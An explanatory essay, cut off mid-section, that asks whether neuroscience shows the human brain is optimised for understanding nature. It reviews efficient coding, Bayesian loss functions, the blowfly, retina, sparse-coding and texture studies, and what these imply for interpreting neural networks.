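# Does neuroscience show that the human brain is optimised for making sense of nature?

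## The claim about the brain and the argument built on it

The light, sound and objects that animals ordinarily encounter are full of regularities. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, solid objects keep their shape as they move, and the parts of a sound that come from one source tend to start and stop together. Neuroscientists call these regularities *natural statistics*, and many think that nervous systems take advantage of them. Some people make the stronger claim that evolution and learning have optimised the human brain for making sense of nature.

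The scientific basis for the claim is two older ideas about perception. The first, *efficient coding*, is the hypothesis that sensory neurons use limited resources to carry as much useful information as possible about natural signals. In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) trace this hypothesis to Attneave and Barlow, who introduced it more than seventy years ago. The second, the *Bayesian brain hypothesis*, is that the brain combines its expectations with sensory evidence using the rules of probability. It has its roots in Helmholtz's nineteenth-century work on perception.

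The claim has since been used outside neuroscience. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, now produce scientific results that nobody can fully explain. The argument is that if the brain is suited to making sense of nature, and the networks learn from nature, then people may be able to understand whatever the networks learn. Physicists already disagree about this. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics, expects computer solutions that physicists cannot understand and finds the prospect unacceptable. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, calls the quest for such understanding short-sighted.

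### The four-premise argument

Written out in steps, the inference from brains to machines runs as follows.

1. Evolution and learning have tuned the human brain to the structure of the natural world.
2. The tuning extends from perception to explanation, so people are well equipped to work out why natural things behave as they do.
3. Networks that train on data from the same world pick up the same structure.
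4. When a network and a person share structure, the person can come to understand the network.

The conclusion is that machine-learned systems have a *human-intelligible explanation*, meaning an account that a person can grasp and use to predict what a system will do. The definition allows the person to use software and diagrams, and even to spend a year studying. A printout of every number inside the network doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, because nobody could predict anything from reading it.

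AI researchers discuss a close relative of this argument. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, splits that hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. (From across a field, what matters about a tree is roughly its position, size and kind, and hardly ever the arrangement of its cells.) The second is that people use these simple summaries in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds, natural or artificial, should converge on the same summaries. If these claims are right, the convergence comes mostly from the structure of the world, so any capable learner would find the summaries and the human brain would need no special tuning to do so. The four-premise argument depends much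 more on biology. It also needs people to be able to find the familiar summaries inside a machine, which the three claims don't establish, since a machine could use a summary without anybody being able to find it there.

**The brain is tuned to nature.** There would be good evidence for this if a researcher first measured natural statistics in the field, then calculated which neural responses would be best for signals of that kind, and only then recorded from real neurons and found the predicted responses. Near-ideal performance on perceptual tasks would also support the premise. It would count against the premise if the match appeared only after the researcher had chosen a standard of "best" to suit the recordings, and more heavily if natural selection often rewarded perception that is useful but wrong. Perception is *veridical* when its contents match the structure of the world, and a brain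 could be very good at keeping an animal alive without much veridical perception.

**The tuning extends to explanation.** People can be good at dealing with something long before they can explain it. They caught thrown objects for tens of thousands of years before Galileo showed that the path is a parabola. Evidence for the premise would be that people without schooling quickly reach correct accounts of how natural systems work, and do so more easily than for equally complex artificial systems. Evidence against it would include stubborn, widely shared errors in untaught ideas about motion or heat, and signs that scientific explanation depends mostly on instruments, notation and mathematics, which are far too recent for the brain to have evolved around them.

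**Networks learn the same structure.** A network consists of many simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The weights then store what the network has learned. Each input produces a pattern of activity in the units. A *representation* is a pattern of activity, in a brain or a network, that stands for something in the input or the world. A *feature* is a single property that a neuron, or a direction in a network's activity, responds to.

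*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting overlap: humans and machines both learn to perform real-world tasks, so natural data must be highly structured. That seems right, but it supports only part of the premise, because two learners can exploit different structure in the same data. The premise would also need *representational convergence*, the tendency of separately trained systems to treat the same inputs as similar or different. This convergence would have to include human brains and persist when a network's design changes. Many networks also train on text that people wrote and photographs that people took and labelled, so any resemblance to a brain may come largely from the people who made the data rather than from nature.

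**Shared structure makes a network understandable.** Whether a network counts as understood depends on what needs explaining. Some research relates a system's outputs to its inputs, for example to explain why it refused one person a loan and granted it to another. The Transmitter's *Trading places* contrasts this older kind of research with *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers look for relationships between the computing elements inside the system. The four-premise argument is about these internal workings, which even an accurate explanation of the loan decisions may leave unexplained.

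Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks mostly begin by assuming that people can understand them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists their working assumptions: networks encode internal variables as features, successive layers combine the features into structured "circuits", and the circuits together carry out algorithms that can be described, at some level, in terms humans understand. The last of these is very nearly the conclusion of the four-premise argument. It is a reasonable working assumption, since people who didn't make it would have little reason to start looking, but it isn't evidence. A person could provide evidence for it by studying an explanation of a network and then correctly predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs. The clearest evidence against it would be an *alien concept*, a distinction that a machine uses and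 that cannot be translated into terms humans understand.

Another difficulty with this last step is that having a representation, or sharing one with a machine, doesn't guarantee being able to explain it. Neuroscientists have human brains themselves, so they share as much structure with the brain as anything could. Yet Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that a mechanistic theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour remains elusive, by which he means an explanation of neural activity in human-understandable concepts. Replacing the brain with a network that predicts it doesn't obviously help, because the result, according to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, is a model of the brain that nobody understands either.

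The argument needs all four premises, so a weakness in any of them weakens the whole argument. If one fails, the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, Golubeva (2022), in *On interpretability in AI*, expects machines to be explainable because people build them and can design them that way. That reason does not depend on any view about evolution or the brain.

### What "optimised" means

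People often use "optimised" simply as praise. In an exact sense, a system is optimised if it is the best, or close to the best, at a stated objective, under stated constraints and in a stated environment.

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells, usually by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes use energy, a cell can fire only so fast, and the same stimulus does not always produce the same number of spikes. A sensory neuron therefore sends the rest of the brain a limited and noisy signal. Park and Pillow give a small example that shows how to measure the value of such a signal.

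Suppose one of four things has happened, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, and each happens equally often in the long run. A *prior* is the probability given to each state of the world before the current evidence arrives, which here is 0.25. The neuron responds with one, two, three or four spikes. Its response changes the probabilities, and the updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and four equally likely possibilities have two. The general formula is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. The information that the neuron carries is the average drop in uncertainty from prior to posterior.

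We can compare two neurons. The first fires once or twice for *a* or *b*, and three or four times for *c* or *d*, with the exact count random in each case. Its response always rules out two possibilities and leaves the other two equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains and the neuron has carried one bit. The second has a separate spike count for each possibility and produces the right count 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong counts. That leaves 1.04 bits of uncertainty, so it has carried only 0.96 bits. By the standard of information, the first neuron is better, even though it never separates *a* from *b*.

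Park and Pillow then compare the neurons to students taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who can always eliminate two answers and guesses between the rest gets half the questions right and fails. A student who knows the answer 80% of the time gets a B-minus, despite having learned 0.04 bits less. The exam and the amount of noise are the same in both cases, so which student did better depends on whether success is measured by information learned or by questions answered correctly.

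For this reason Park and Pillow build their definition of an optimal code from four ingredients:

- an environment, in the form of a prior over stimuli;
- an encoding model, which gives the probability of each neural response to each stimulus;
- a resource limit, such as a maximum firing rate or an energy budget;
- a *loss function*, a rule that says how bad each kind of error is, and so what counts as optimal.

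Let *x* be the stimulus, *y* the response and θ the adjustable settings of the encoder. The optimal code is the θ that minimises the average loss E[*L*(*P*(*x* | *y*, θ))] while keeping the resource use *C*(θ) within the limit *c*. *P*(*x* | *y*, θ) is the posterior, so *L* measures how bad the animal's state of uncertainty is after a response. The resource limit is necessary because without it the best code is usually an absurd one with an unlimited number of spikes.

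A second example from the same paper shows how much depends on the loss function. Two neurons encode two independent quantities. Suppose, for illustration, that these are the height and distance of a branch an animal is about to jump to. Before the animal looks, its uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 10. (The standard deviation measures spread and is roughly the size of a typical error.) There are three possible encoders. The first measures height very well and distance not at all, leaving standard deviations of (1, 10). The second measures height fairly well and distance poorly, leaving (2, 7). The third measures both equally well, leaving (5, 5).

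| Encoder | Errors left | Product (sets the entropy) | Sum of deviations | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 10) | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | (2, 7) | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 25 | 10 | **50** |

Lower is better in every column, and a different encoder does best in each. For bell-shaped uncertainty like this, entropy depends only on the product of the two deviations. The first encoder reduces that product from 100 to 10 and so carries log₂(100/10), or about 3.3 bits, against 2.8 for the second and 2 for the third. But it discards everything about distance, which the animal needs when it jumps. Entropy doesn't reflect this problem because stretching the uncertainty tenfold in one direction and squeezing it tenfold in the other leaves the product unchanged. Adding the deviations makes a large error on one quantity harder to offset with a small error on the other, and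 the second encoder does best. Adding the variances, which are squared deviations, gives the largest error more weight, so the third encoder does best because its errors are balanced. It also does best if only the worst error on either quantity matters.

These standards can be placed on one scale by raising each deviation to a power *p* and adding the results. When *p* is close to zero the ranking agrees with entropy, *p* = 1 gives the sum of deviations, *p* = 2 gives the sum of variances, and as *p* grows without limit only the worst error counts. Of the three encoders, the first does best when *p* is below a value just under 0.4, the second from there to about 1.7, and the third above that. The right value of *p* depends on how much errors of different sizes harm the animal.

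Neuroscientists have often used information as the default when they don't know an animal's loss function, and Park and Pillow find no justification for this. They reanalysed a classic recording from the blowfly's visual system, which biologists had interpreted for forty years as a case of maximal information, and found that another loss function fitted better. But they concede that their framework has many degrees of freedom, and that different combinations of constraint and loss can make the same code "optimal". A researcher who picks the loss function afterwards can probably find one that makes the neuron look optimal, whatever it does. The finding that a neuron is optimal under some loss function is therefore weak evidence without an independent reason for choosing that loss, such as a measurement of how much different mistakes harm the animal.

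By this standard, the sentence "the human brain is optimised for making sense of nature" leaves most of the required details unspecified. It names an environment, nature, but not which parts of it, and it gives no encoding model or resource limit. "Making sense" suggests an objective, but it doesn't settle whether a brain that predicts well and explains badly has done a good job, or how a small error about everything compares with total ignorance about one thing. The premise about explanation needs a loss function that penalises bad explanations. The experiments on sensory neurons use loss functions that penalise errors about a stimulus, and success on those doesn't automatically mean success at explanation.

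### Adapted, locally optimal, globally optimal

Even with the objective fixed, a trait can be adapted, locally optimal or globally optimal, and people who argue from evolution tend to confuse the three. A trait is *adapted* if natural selection shaped it because it helped ancestors to survive and reproduce. It only had to do better than the alternatives that actually arose. A trait is *locally optimal* if no small change would improve it. It is *globally optimal* if no other design that the constraints allow would do better, including designs that have never evolved. Biologists often picture a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, and a population at the top of a foothill will stay there even if there is a mountain nearby, because every path to the mountain starts downhill.

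In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard warning against assuming that an adapted trait is optimal. They attacked the "adaptationist programme", in which biologists break an organism into separate traits and tell an adaptive story about each. If a trait looks imperfect, the adaptationist calls it a compromise between competing demands, so the imperfection becomes an adaptation too and no observation can count against the story. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left over where arches meet beneath a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, they hold mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had wanted the spaces for the mosaics.

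*The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* also lists alternatives that an adaptationist ought to rule out first. Some genetic variants spread by chance. Some structures are by-products of the growth of others. There may be several adaptive peaks, and which one a lineage climbs can be an accident of where it started. Body plans and developmental pathways prevent many evolutionary changes. And the present use of a trait may differ from the reason it arose. A male tyrannosaur may have used his front legs to stimulate his partner, but that would not explain why they got so small.

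The same reasoning applies to human science as to the tyrannosaur's legs. People now use their brains to do physics, and do it rather well, but this current use does not show whether selection ever favoured brains for understanding nature. The ability may instead be a by-product of selection for something else, such as making tools or keeping track of other people. A by-product can still work very well, so this does not imply that human understanding is poor. But nobody can infer that the brain is near the best possible device for explaining nature from the fact that it evolved in nature.

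Biologists disagree about how far the warning goes. Queller (1995) answered it with a parody, *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, subtitled as a critique of a "rhetorical programme". Gould, who said he wrote virtually all of the 1979 paper, later described its target narrowly. In remarks that Edge published, he said that natural selection "obviously happens", and that he was objecting to the notion that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. On that reading, the warning doesn't rule out optimality models that could be shown to be wrong. A biologist who states the objective and the constraints in advance, derives a number and then measures the real value isn't telling the kind of story that Gould and Lewontin complained about.

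### An optimum that has nothing to do with understanding

Claims that the brain is optimal can fail, as one about its wiring did. Neurons connect through long, branching fibres that take a lot of resources to grow and maintain. In 1899 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that biologists must consider laws that conserve "wire" to explain the design of neurons. In 1926 Cecil Murray applied a similar principle to blood vessels, minimising their volume. The optimal wiring hypothesis grew out of this tradition. It treats a network of fibres as a set of infinitely thin wires and holds that their total length is as short as possible.

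One strength of the hypothesis is that it has exact consequences. Mathematicians call the shortest network connecting a set of points a Steiner graph, and it saves length by adding junctions between the points. In one illustration from *Surface optimization governs the local design of physical networks* (Meng, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), direct links between the points have a total length of about 26.1, compared with about 22.0 for the Steiner graph. Every junction in a Steiner graph splits one link into exactly two, and the three links at a junction lie in one plane and meet at 120 degrees.

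Meng and colleagues checked the rules against three-dimensional reconstructions of six kinds of physical network: human neurons, fruit fly neurons, human blood vessels, tropical trees, corals and the small plant arabidopsis. All three rules failed. In the human neurons, 215,957 junctions were simple forks, but 47,920, about 17%, split three ways, and thousands more split into more than three branches. In the fly neurons, 6.5% of junctions split three ways. Most forks were not quite flat, though they were flatter than random branching would make them. The rule about angles failed worst. The angles were spread over a broad range and did not peak at 120 degrees in any of the six kinds of network.

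Meng and colleagues argue that the mistake is to treat a fibre as a line. A real fibre has thickness, and where fibres join, their surfaces have to merge smoothly. So they replaced length with surface area. Each link becomes a sleeve with a minimum circumference, and the task is to connect the points with the least total surface. The equations match some that string theorists had already learned to handle, which makes a hopeless-looking calculation possible. When the links are very thin, the answer reduces to the old rules. As they thicken, two neighbouring forks move closer together, and once the circumference reaches about 0.83 of the spacing, the forks merge into a single three-way split, which length minimisation forbids.

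The surface model also accounts for the odd angles. When a side branch is much thinner than the fibre it leaves, with a circumference below about 0.6 of the main one, surface area is smallest if the main fibre runs straight on and the branch leaves at a right angle. Such sprouts made up 18.4% of the human neuron forks in which the two main links had similar thickness. Meng and colleagues identified 4,003 sprouts in the human data, and 3,911 of them ended in a synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another. Neurons can apparently use these sprouts to reach their neighbours with little extra surface area.

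This is about as good as optimality reasoning gets in this subject. The older hypothesis made definite predictions, measurements contradicted them, and a different objective fit the same data better. But the result also shows that "the brain is optimised" need not have much to do with knowledge. The objective here is saving building material. The same rule describes the branches of corals and tropical trees, which presumably have no beliefs, and a brain that followed it exactly could still be full of false ones.

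The fit is also local, which matters for claims about optimal design. Meng and colleagues modelled small, tree-like pieces of network around the junctions. Away from the junctions, their model predicts straight, uniform cylinders, but real fibres are not like that, and for neurons the quantity minimised must include volume as well as surface. Over whole networks, the total length was on average 25% greater than that of the Steiner graph. Meng and colleagues suggest that functional demands may have more influence at larger scales, where efficient junctions do not guarantee that the whole network is efficient. For the brain, those demands would include whatever its circuits do with the signals they carry, and measuring branching angles does not help us work out what that is.

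## How sensory neurons match the statistics of natural signals

Much of what reaches the eye is predictable from the rest. If one point on a wall is white, the next probably is too, and neurons that signal each point separately use part of their limited range to repeat information. The psychologist Fred Attneave described this predictability in images in 1954. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow applied the idea to neurons, hypothesising that the early stages of a sensory pathway recode signals to remove the predictable part.

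Barlow measured *redundancy* as R = 1 − I/C, where I is the information a code carries and C is the most it could carry. Atick's *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (1992) calculates this for written English. The 26 letters and the space could carry 4.75 bits each if writers used them equally often and in random order. Some letters are much more common than others, as E is than Z, which reduces the information to 4.03 bits per character. Each letter also depends on the ones before it, so that H often follows T and Q hardly ever does, which reduces it further to about 1.4 bits. Written English is therefore about 70% redundant, and television engineers in the 1950s estimated that natural images are more than 90% redundant.

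A brain could gain a lot by removing redundancy. Atick collects old estimates that the light-sensitive cells of the human eye take in more than five million bits a second, while the deeper stages of vision handle 40 or 50. These estimates are rough, but they differ by a factor of about 100,000. Barlow later suggested a second benefit, which has more to do with making sense of nature. To learn that one event predicts another, an animal needs to know how often the two would coincide by chance. If its brain represents events with statistically independent elements, it can calculate this by multiplying two probabilities instead of storing a separate number for every possible coincidence.

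English is redundant because some symbols are used more often than others and because symbols depend on one another. Visual signals are redundant for the same two reasons. The classic evidence about unequal use comes from a fly, and the classic evidence about dependence from the retinas of cats and monkeys.

### One neuron in a fly's eye

The large monopolar cells behind the photoreceptors of the blowfly's compound eye are neurons that respond to contrast. Contrast here means the brightness at a point minus the average brightness around it, divided by that average. It is −1 at a perfectly black point and has no upper limit, but the cell can respond only within a limited range. If the cell is too sensitive, every strong contrast drives it to its maximum and it cannot distinguish between them, and if it is not sensitive enough, most contrasts produce nearly the same weak response.

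In 1981 Simon Laughlin worked out which response curve would let a cell carry the most information about contrast. If noise is negligible, a given contrast always produces the same response, so the information the cell carries equals the entropy of its responses. That entropy is highest when every response level is equally common.

For example, suppose that a fly sees eight different contrasts in 32 glances and that, from darkest to brightest, they occur 1, 2, 5, 8, 8, 5, 2 and 1 times. Its neuron has four response levels. If each level covers two neighbouring contrasts, the levels occur 3, 13, 13 and 3 times, and the neuron carries 1.70 bits per glance. If instead the lowest level covers the three darkest contrasts, the highest covers the three brightest, and the two most common contrasts have a level each, every level occurs 8 times. The neuron then carries 2 bits per glance, the most that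 four levels can carry.

The same reasoning gives a smooth curve when there are many levels. Let P(c) be the probability density of contrast *c*, and let *o* = g(c) be the response, which rises from 0 to a maximum *o*ₘₐₓ. A narrow range of contrasts d*c* produces a narrow range of responses d*o*, and the two must be equally frequent, so P(o) d*o* = P(c) d*c*. Equal use of all responses means that P(o) = 1/*o*ₘₐₓ. Substituting this and integrating from the lowest possible contrast gives

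g(c) = *o*ₘₐₓ ∫₋₁ᶜ P(c′) d*c*′.

The integral is the cumulative distribution, the fraction of natural contrasts lower than *c*. A contrast higher than 60% of those in the fly's surroundings should therefore produce 60% of the maximum response. The response curve is steepest at the most common contrasts, which the fly most often has to tell apart.

Once the contrasts are measured, this prediction has no adjustable numbers. *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Laughlin measured them. He photographed woodland and lakeside vegetation, measured brightness along horizontal lines, as a turning fly would scan them, and blurred the result to match the fly's eyesight. He then recorded from six cells while a small light suddenly brightened or dimmed. The responses lay close to the predicted curve. Laughlin measured the scenes before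 recording from the cells, as the tuning premise requires, and many neuroscientists regard his result as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's idea.

The evidence from other animals is less clear. *Network Adaptation Improves Temporal Representation of Naturalistic Stimuli in Drosophila Eye* reports that when fruit flies watched naturalistic flicker, the responses of the same class of cell spread over a wider range within seconds, roughly as efficient coding predicts. Salamanders provide a harder test, because they grow up in water and may move to land as adults. According to *Spatiotemporal visual statistics of aquatic environments in the natural habitats of zebrafish*, researchers who compared salamander retinal cells before and after the move found no change in the response curves. This would count against the theory if the two habitats had very different contrasts, but the researchers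 did not measure the contrasts, and the curves were close to a theoretical optimum in both phases.

### The same recordings, a different objective

Park and Pillow found a loss function that fits Laughlin's blowfly recording better than information does. They considered an ideal observer who has to estimate the contrast from the neuron's response alone, and they penalised each error by its size raised to a power *p*. An error four times as large is sixteen times as bad when *p* = 2, but only twice as bad when *p* = 1/2. As *p* approaches zero, the best response curve approaches the one Laughlin proposed.

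When the neuron has many response levels, their solution makes the slope of the best curve at any contrast proportional to P(c) raised to the power 1/(1 + *p*). In the example above, the most common contrasts were eight times as frequent as the rarest, so the curve that maximises information is eight times as steep there. With *p* = 1/2 the best curve is four times as steep, and with *p* = 2 only twice. A larger *p* moves some of the neuron's range from common contrasts to rare ones, because the levels are far apart and the errors are big at rare contrasts.

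The curves that Park and Pillow fitted to the blowfly data give these responses, as percentages of the full range:

| Contrast | Maximal information | Exponent 1/2 | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| 0 | 60 | 52 | 53 |
| +0.5 | 89 | 79 | 82 |

Across the ten points that Laughlin plotted, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the prediction drops from 0.051 to 0.015 of the range. The real cells also use middling responses more than extreme ones. This preference is incompatible with maximal information. An exponent of 1/2 predicts it, while exponents of 1 and 2 predict a stronger preference than the cells show.

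Park and Pillow's curve clearly fits better, but they chose its exponent to match the data, whereas Laughlin derived his curve from a principle and then compared it with the cells. Park and Pillow tried exponents from 1/2 to 4 in steps of 1/2, alongside the information-maximising curve, and kept the one that came closest. Because 1/2 was the smallest exponent they tried, the data probably show only that the true value is somewhere between 0 and 1.

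Researchers can also choose the scale on which they measure contrast, and this choice affects the size of an error. Park and Pillow acknowledge that a different scale would have changed the result. Laughlin's curve doesn't have this problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change the ranking of contrasts. But for any exponent above zero, a researcher who could choose the scale freely could make almost any smoothly rising curve optimal.

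Schaffner and colleagues offer an independent reason for the exponent. They imagine a fly that repeatedly chooses between two objects, such as flowers, where the one with the higher contrast gives more food. If the reward rises linearly with contrast, confusing two similar flowers loses the fly little food, and confusing two very different ones loses it a lot. The response curve that loses the least food is the one for *p* = 1/2, and they derive this without fitting anything to the cells. However, a preprint of the reanalysis had been public since 2017, and Schaffner and colleagues cite its exponent, so they were not predicting an unknown number. Nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's survival, and Schaffner and colleagues themselves call the fly evidence anecdotal.

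By the formula in the reanalysis, the curve for *p* = 1/2 carries only about 0.09 bits per response less than the information-maximising curve, whereas evenly spaced levels lost 0.30 bits in the example with eight contrasts. The blowfly's cell is therefore close to the best possible by Laughlin's standard, even though another standard describes it better. The evidence that its response curve suits natural contrasts remains strong after the reanalysis, but the curve's purpose is now less certain.

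### Bright light and dim light

Neighbouring photoreceptors receive similar light, so their signals are redundant even if each photoreceptor uses its range well. Around 1990, Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich set out to calculate how a retina should handle this redundancy.

If two neighbouring photoreceptors have signals that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference (each divided by √2) are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The sum indicates how bright the area is, and the difference indicates whether there is an edge between the two points. The sum varies so much more that it would take up nearly all the range of the neurons downstream. Amplifying the difference about 4.4 times as much as the sum prevents this by making the two vary equally. Engineers call this *whitening*, because it leaves a signal with equal power at every frequency, as in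 white light.

For a whole image, the calculation uses spatial frequency, which is high for fine patterns and low for coarse ones. In the 1980s David Field found that the power in natural scenes falls roughly as 1/*f*², where *f* is the frequency, so fine patterns are much fainter than coarse ones. If K(*f*) is the strength with which the retina passes on each frequency, the output has a power of K(*f*)²/*f*². Whitening makes this constant, so K(*f*) must rise in proportion to *f*. A neuron can filter an image this way by responding positively to light in a small central patch and negatively to light in the surrounding ring. Ganglion cells, whose fibres carry the retina's output to the brain, have this arrangement.

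The best way to encode an image also depends on noise. Light arrives in random packets, and the fewer there are, the noisier the signal. In bright light the noise in the two photoreceptors might have a variance of 0.001, so the difference signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise. In dim light the noise might have a variance of 1. The sum is still nearly twice as strong as the noise, but the difference is only a tenth as strong, and amplifying it would fill the optic nerve with noise. Averaging over neighbouring points works better, although it blurs the image. The theory therefore predicts that a retina should whiten in bright light and smooth in dim light.

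Atick reproduces recordings from cats and behavioural measurements from monkeys that follow this pattern. In bright light, sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies and falls off for coarse patterns. As the experimenter dims the light by successive factors of ten, the peak disappears and sensitivity becomes highest for coarse patterns. I think the fly gives the cleaner calculation, but this match is arguably more impressive, because one principle accounts for two opposite behaviours and the experimenter can switch between them by changing the light level.

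The principle allows other objectives. Park and Pillow show that whitening is no longer the best policy if large errors matter enough, even with very little noise. In one of their cases, minimising squared error leaves the correlations between neurons exactly as strong as those in the image, and penalising large errors more heavily makes them stronger still. Researchers also disagree about what does the whitening. Kuang and colleagues argued in 2012 that the small, constant movements of the eye remove much of the correlation before the retina's wiring can.

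More recently, in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes*, Ding, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied what a retina can tell apart, without relying on whitening. They recorded from salamander ganglion cells and built a computer model that reproduced the cells' average responses and noise. They then trained a second network to generate natural images and used it to find small changes that turn one natural image into another. The model retina distinguished these natural changes better than random changes with the same number of dimensions. It was especially good at detecting local motion, such as an object moving against its background, and comparatively poor at detecting motion of the whole scene, which an animal's own eye movements constantly produce.

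This goes well beyond the older theory, which assumed bell-shaped statistics and simple filters. But random changes are a weak comparison because they contain a lot of fine detail that any eye would blur, so part of the advantage might appear in a retina with no special adaptation to nature. The study also calculated discrimination in a model of the cells, and only for very small changes.

### Edges from sparse coding

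Whitening removes only the correlations between pairs of points, and natural images have other structure too. If a computer scrambles a photograph while preserving every pairwise correlation, the result looks like cloud, with no edges or objects. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed an objective that takes account of this other structure. The objective was *sparse coding*, in which a system describes each input with a few active elements from a large set.

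They treated a patch of an image, *I*(x), as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ(x), each multiplied by an activity *a*ᵢ, and minimised the cost

E = Σₓ [*I*(x) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(*a*ᵢ).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty for activity, weighted by λ. One of their choices for S was log(1 + *a*²), which favours a few strong activities over many weak ones. S is 1.61 for one element with an activity of 2 but totals 2.77 for four elements with an activity of 1, although the squared activities sum to 4 in both cases.

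The patterns started out random. For each patch, a program found the activities that minimised the objective function, then adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns this way on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenery. Most patterns turned into short, striped edge detectors, each with its own position, orientation and width. They closely resembled the preferred stimuli of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

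The program had no built-in information about edges, so they must have come from the combination of the photographs and the requirement for sparseness. This is good evidence that V1 suits the structure of natural scenes, but weaker evidence that sparseness is V1's purpose. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described simple cells more than thirty years earlier, so the result explained a known fact rather than predicting a new one. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski also obtained edge filters from natural scenes, but their objective was to make the outputs as independent of one another as possible. Edges are apparently so prominent in natural images that several reasonable objectives produce edge filters.

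### Textures and depth

Studies of texture suggest that the match between neurons and natural signals extends beyond the eye and V1. A texture such as gravel or bark has no fixed arrangement, only typical relationships between neighbouring points. Perceiving these relationships depends on the second visual area, V2, and on areas beyond it.

In 2014 Hermundstad and colleagues reduced natural photographs to black and white squares and analysed them in two-by-two blocks. Ten numbers describe the statistics of such blocks. One is the overall proportion of white, others measure correlations among pairs or triples of squares, and the last measures whether the number of black squares in a block tends to be even or odd. They measured how much each number varied from one patch of a natural scene to the next. They then generated artificial textures and asked people to find a strip of texture in one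 of four positions on a background of random squares, or a strip of random squares on a textured background. The statistics that varied most in nature were the easiest to see, and variation in nature also predicted how easily people saw combinations of two statistics.

The work on the retina predicts the opposite, that the signals that vary most should receive the least amplification. The predictions differ because noise enters at different points. If most of the noise arises after amplification, the system should boost weak signals. But if a signal is already noisy when it arrives, boosting it also boosts its noise, so the system should concentrate on signals that vary a lot. Texture signals arrive noisy because a statistic estimated from a small patch is based on a small sample. This is a good reason to expect the reversal, but since the theory can predict either result depending on the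 noise, testing it requires good measurements of that noise.

In 2020 Teşileanu and colleagues added a third shade, grey, which raised the number of statistics to 66, and tested people in more than 300 directions. Most of the predicted thresholds were accurate, but the errors were much larger in a few directions, for reasons that are still unclear. In 2021 Caramellino and colleagues trained rats to distinguish structured textures from random ones, using a separate group for each of four kinds of structure. The rats' sensitivities agreed with those of humans and with the variability in natural images. Laboratory rats presumably see few natural scenes, so evolution may be responsible for much of the match, although seeing the edges and surfaces in their cages may also contribute.

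Neurons further from the eye may be optimised for a different objective. *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality* (Manning, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) examines binocular disparity, the small difference between a point's positions in the two eyes' images, which the brain uses to judge depth. Most disparities in everyday life are close to zero, because surfaces are mostly smooth and people look at the things in front of them. The study pooled earlier recordings from 1,007 macaque neurons in V1, V2 and the middle temporal area (MT). MT is a later stage of the *dorsal stream*, the pathway that handles motion and guides action.

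For each area they calculated *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely a group of neurons distinguishes a stimulus from slightly different ones. They then looked for the exponent *n* that made Fisher information proportional to the frequency of each disparity raised to the power *n*. A code that maximises information has *n* = 2. This is Laughlin's rule in another form, since with constant noise Fisher information is the square of the response curve's slope. A code that best discriminates between stimuli spreads its precision more evenly, with *n* = 0.5.

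When the disparities came from people preparing food, the best exponents were 1.5 for V1 and 1.6 for V2, which were 1.3 to 1.4 times as high as the exponent for MT. With disparities from people walking outdoors, the ratio was 1.7. Much of the shift occurs because MT neurons tend to prefer larger disparities. Its direction agrees with what Manning and colleagues had expected, a move from preserving information towards supporting discrimination. However, none of the areas matched either ideal value, and the disparities came from three humans while the neurons came from monkeys. For food preparation, the V2 neurons also did not show the bias towards near objects that the statistics predicted.

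### Other purposes, and how close is close

Barlow's critics have long objected that seeing serves action, and that an animal gains nothing from information it never uses. Experiments on people now support this objection. Schaffner and colleagues asked participants which of two striped patches was closer to a diagonal. In one condition, every correct answer earned 15 Swiss francs. In the other, the payment ranged from 1 to 46 francs and was higher the closer the chosen patch was to a diagonal. The patches had the same distribution in both conditions, with near-horizontal and near-vertical stripes the most common, as in natural scenes.

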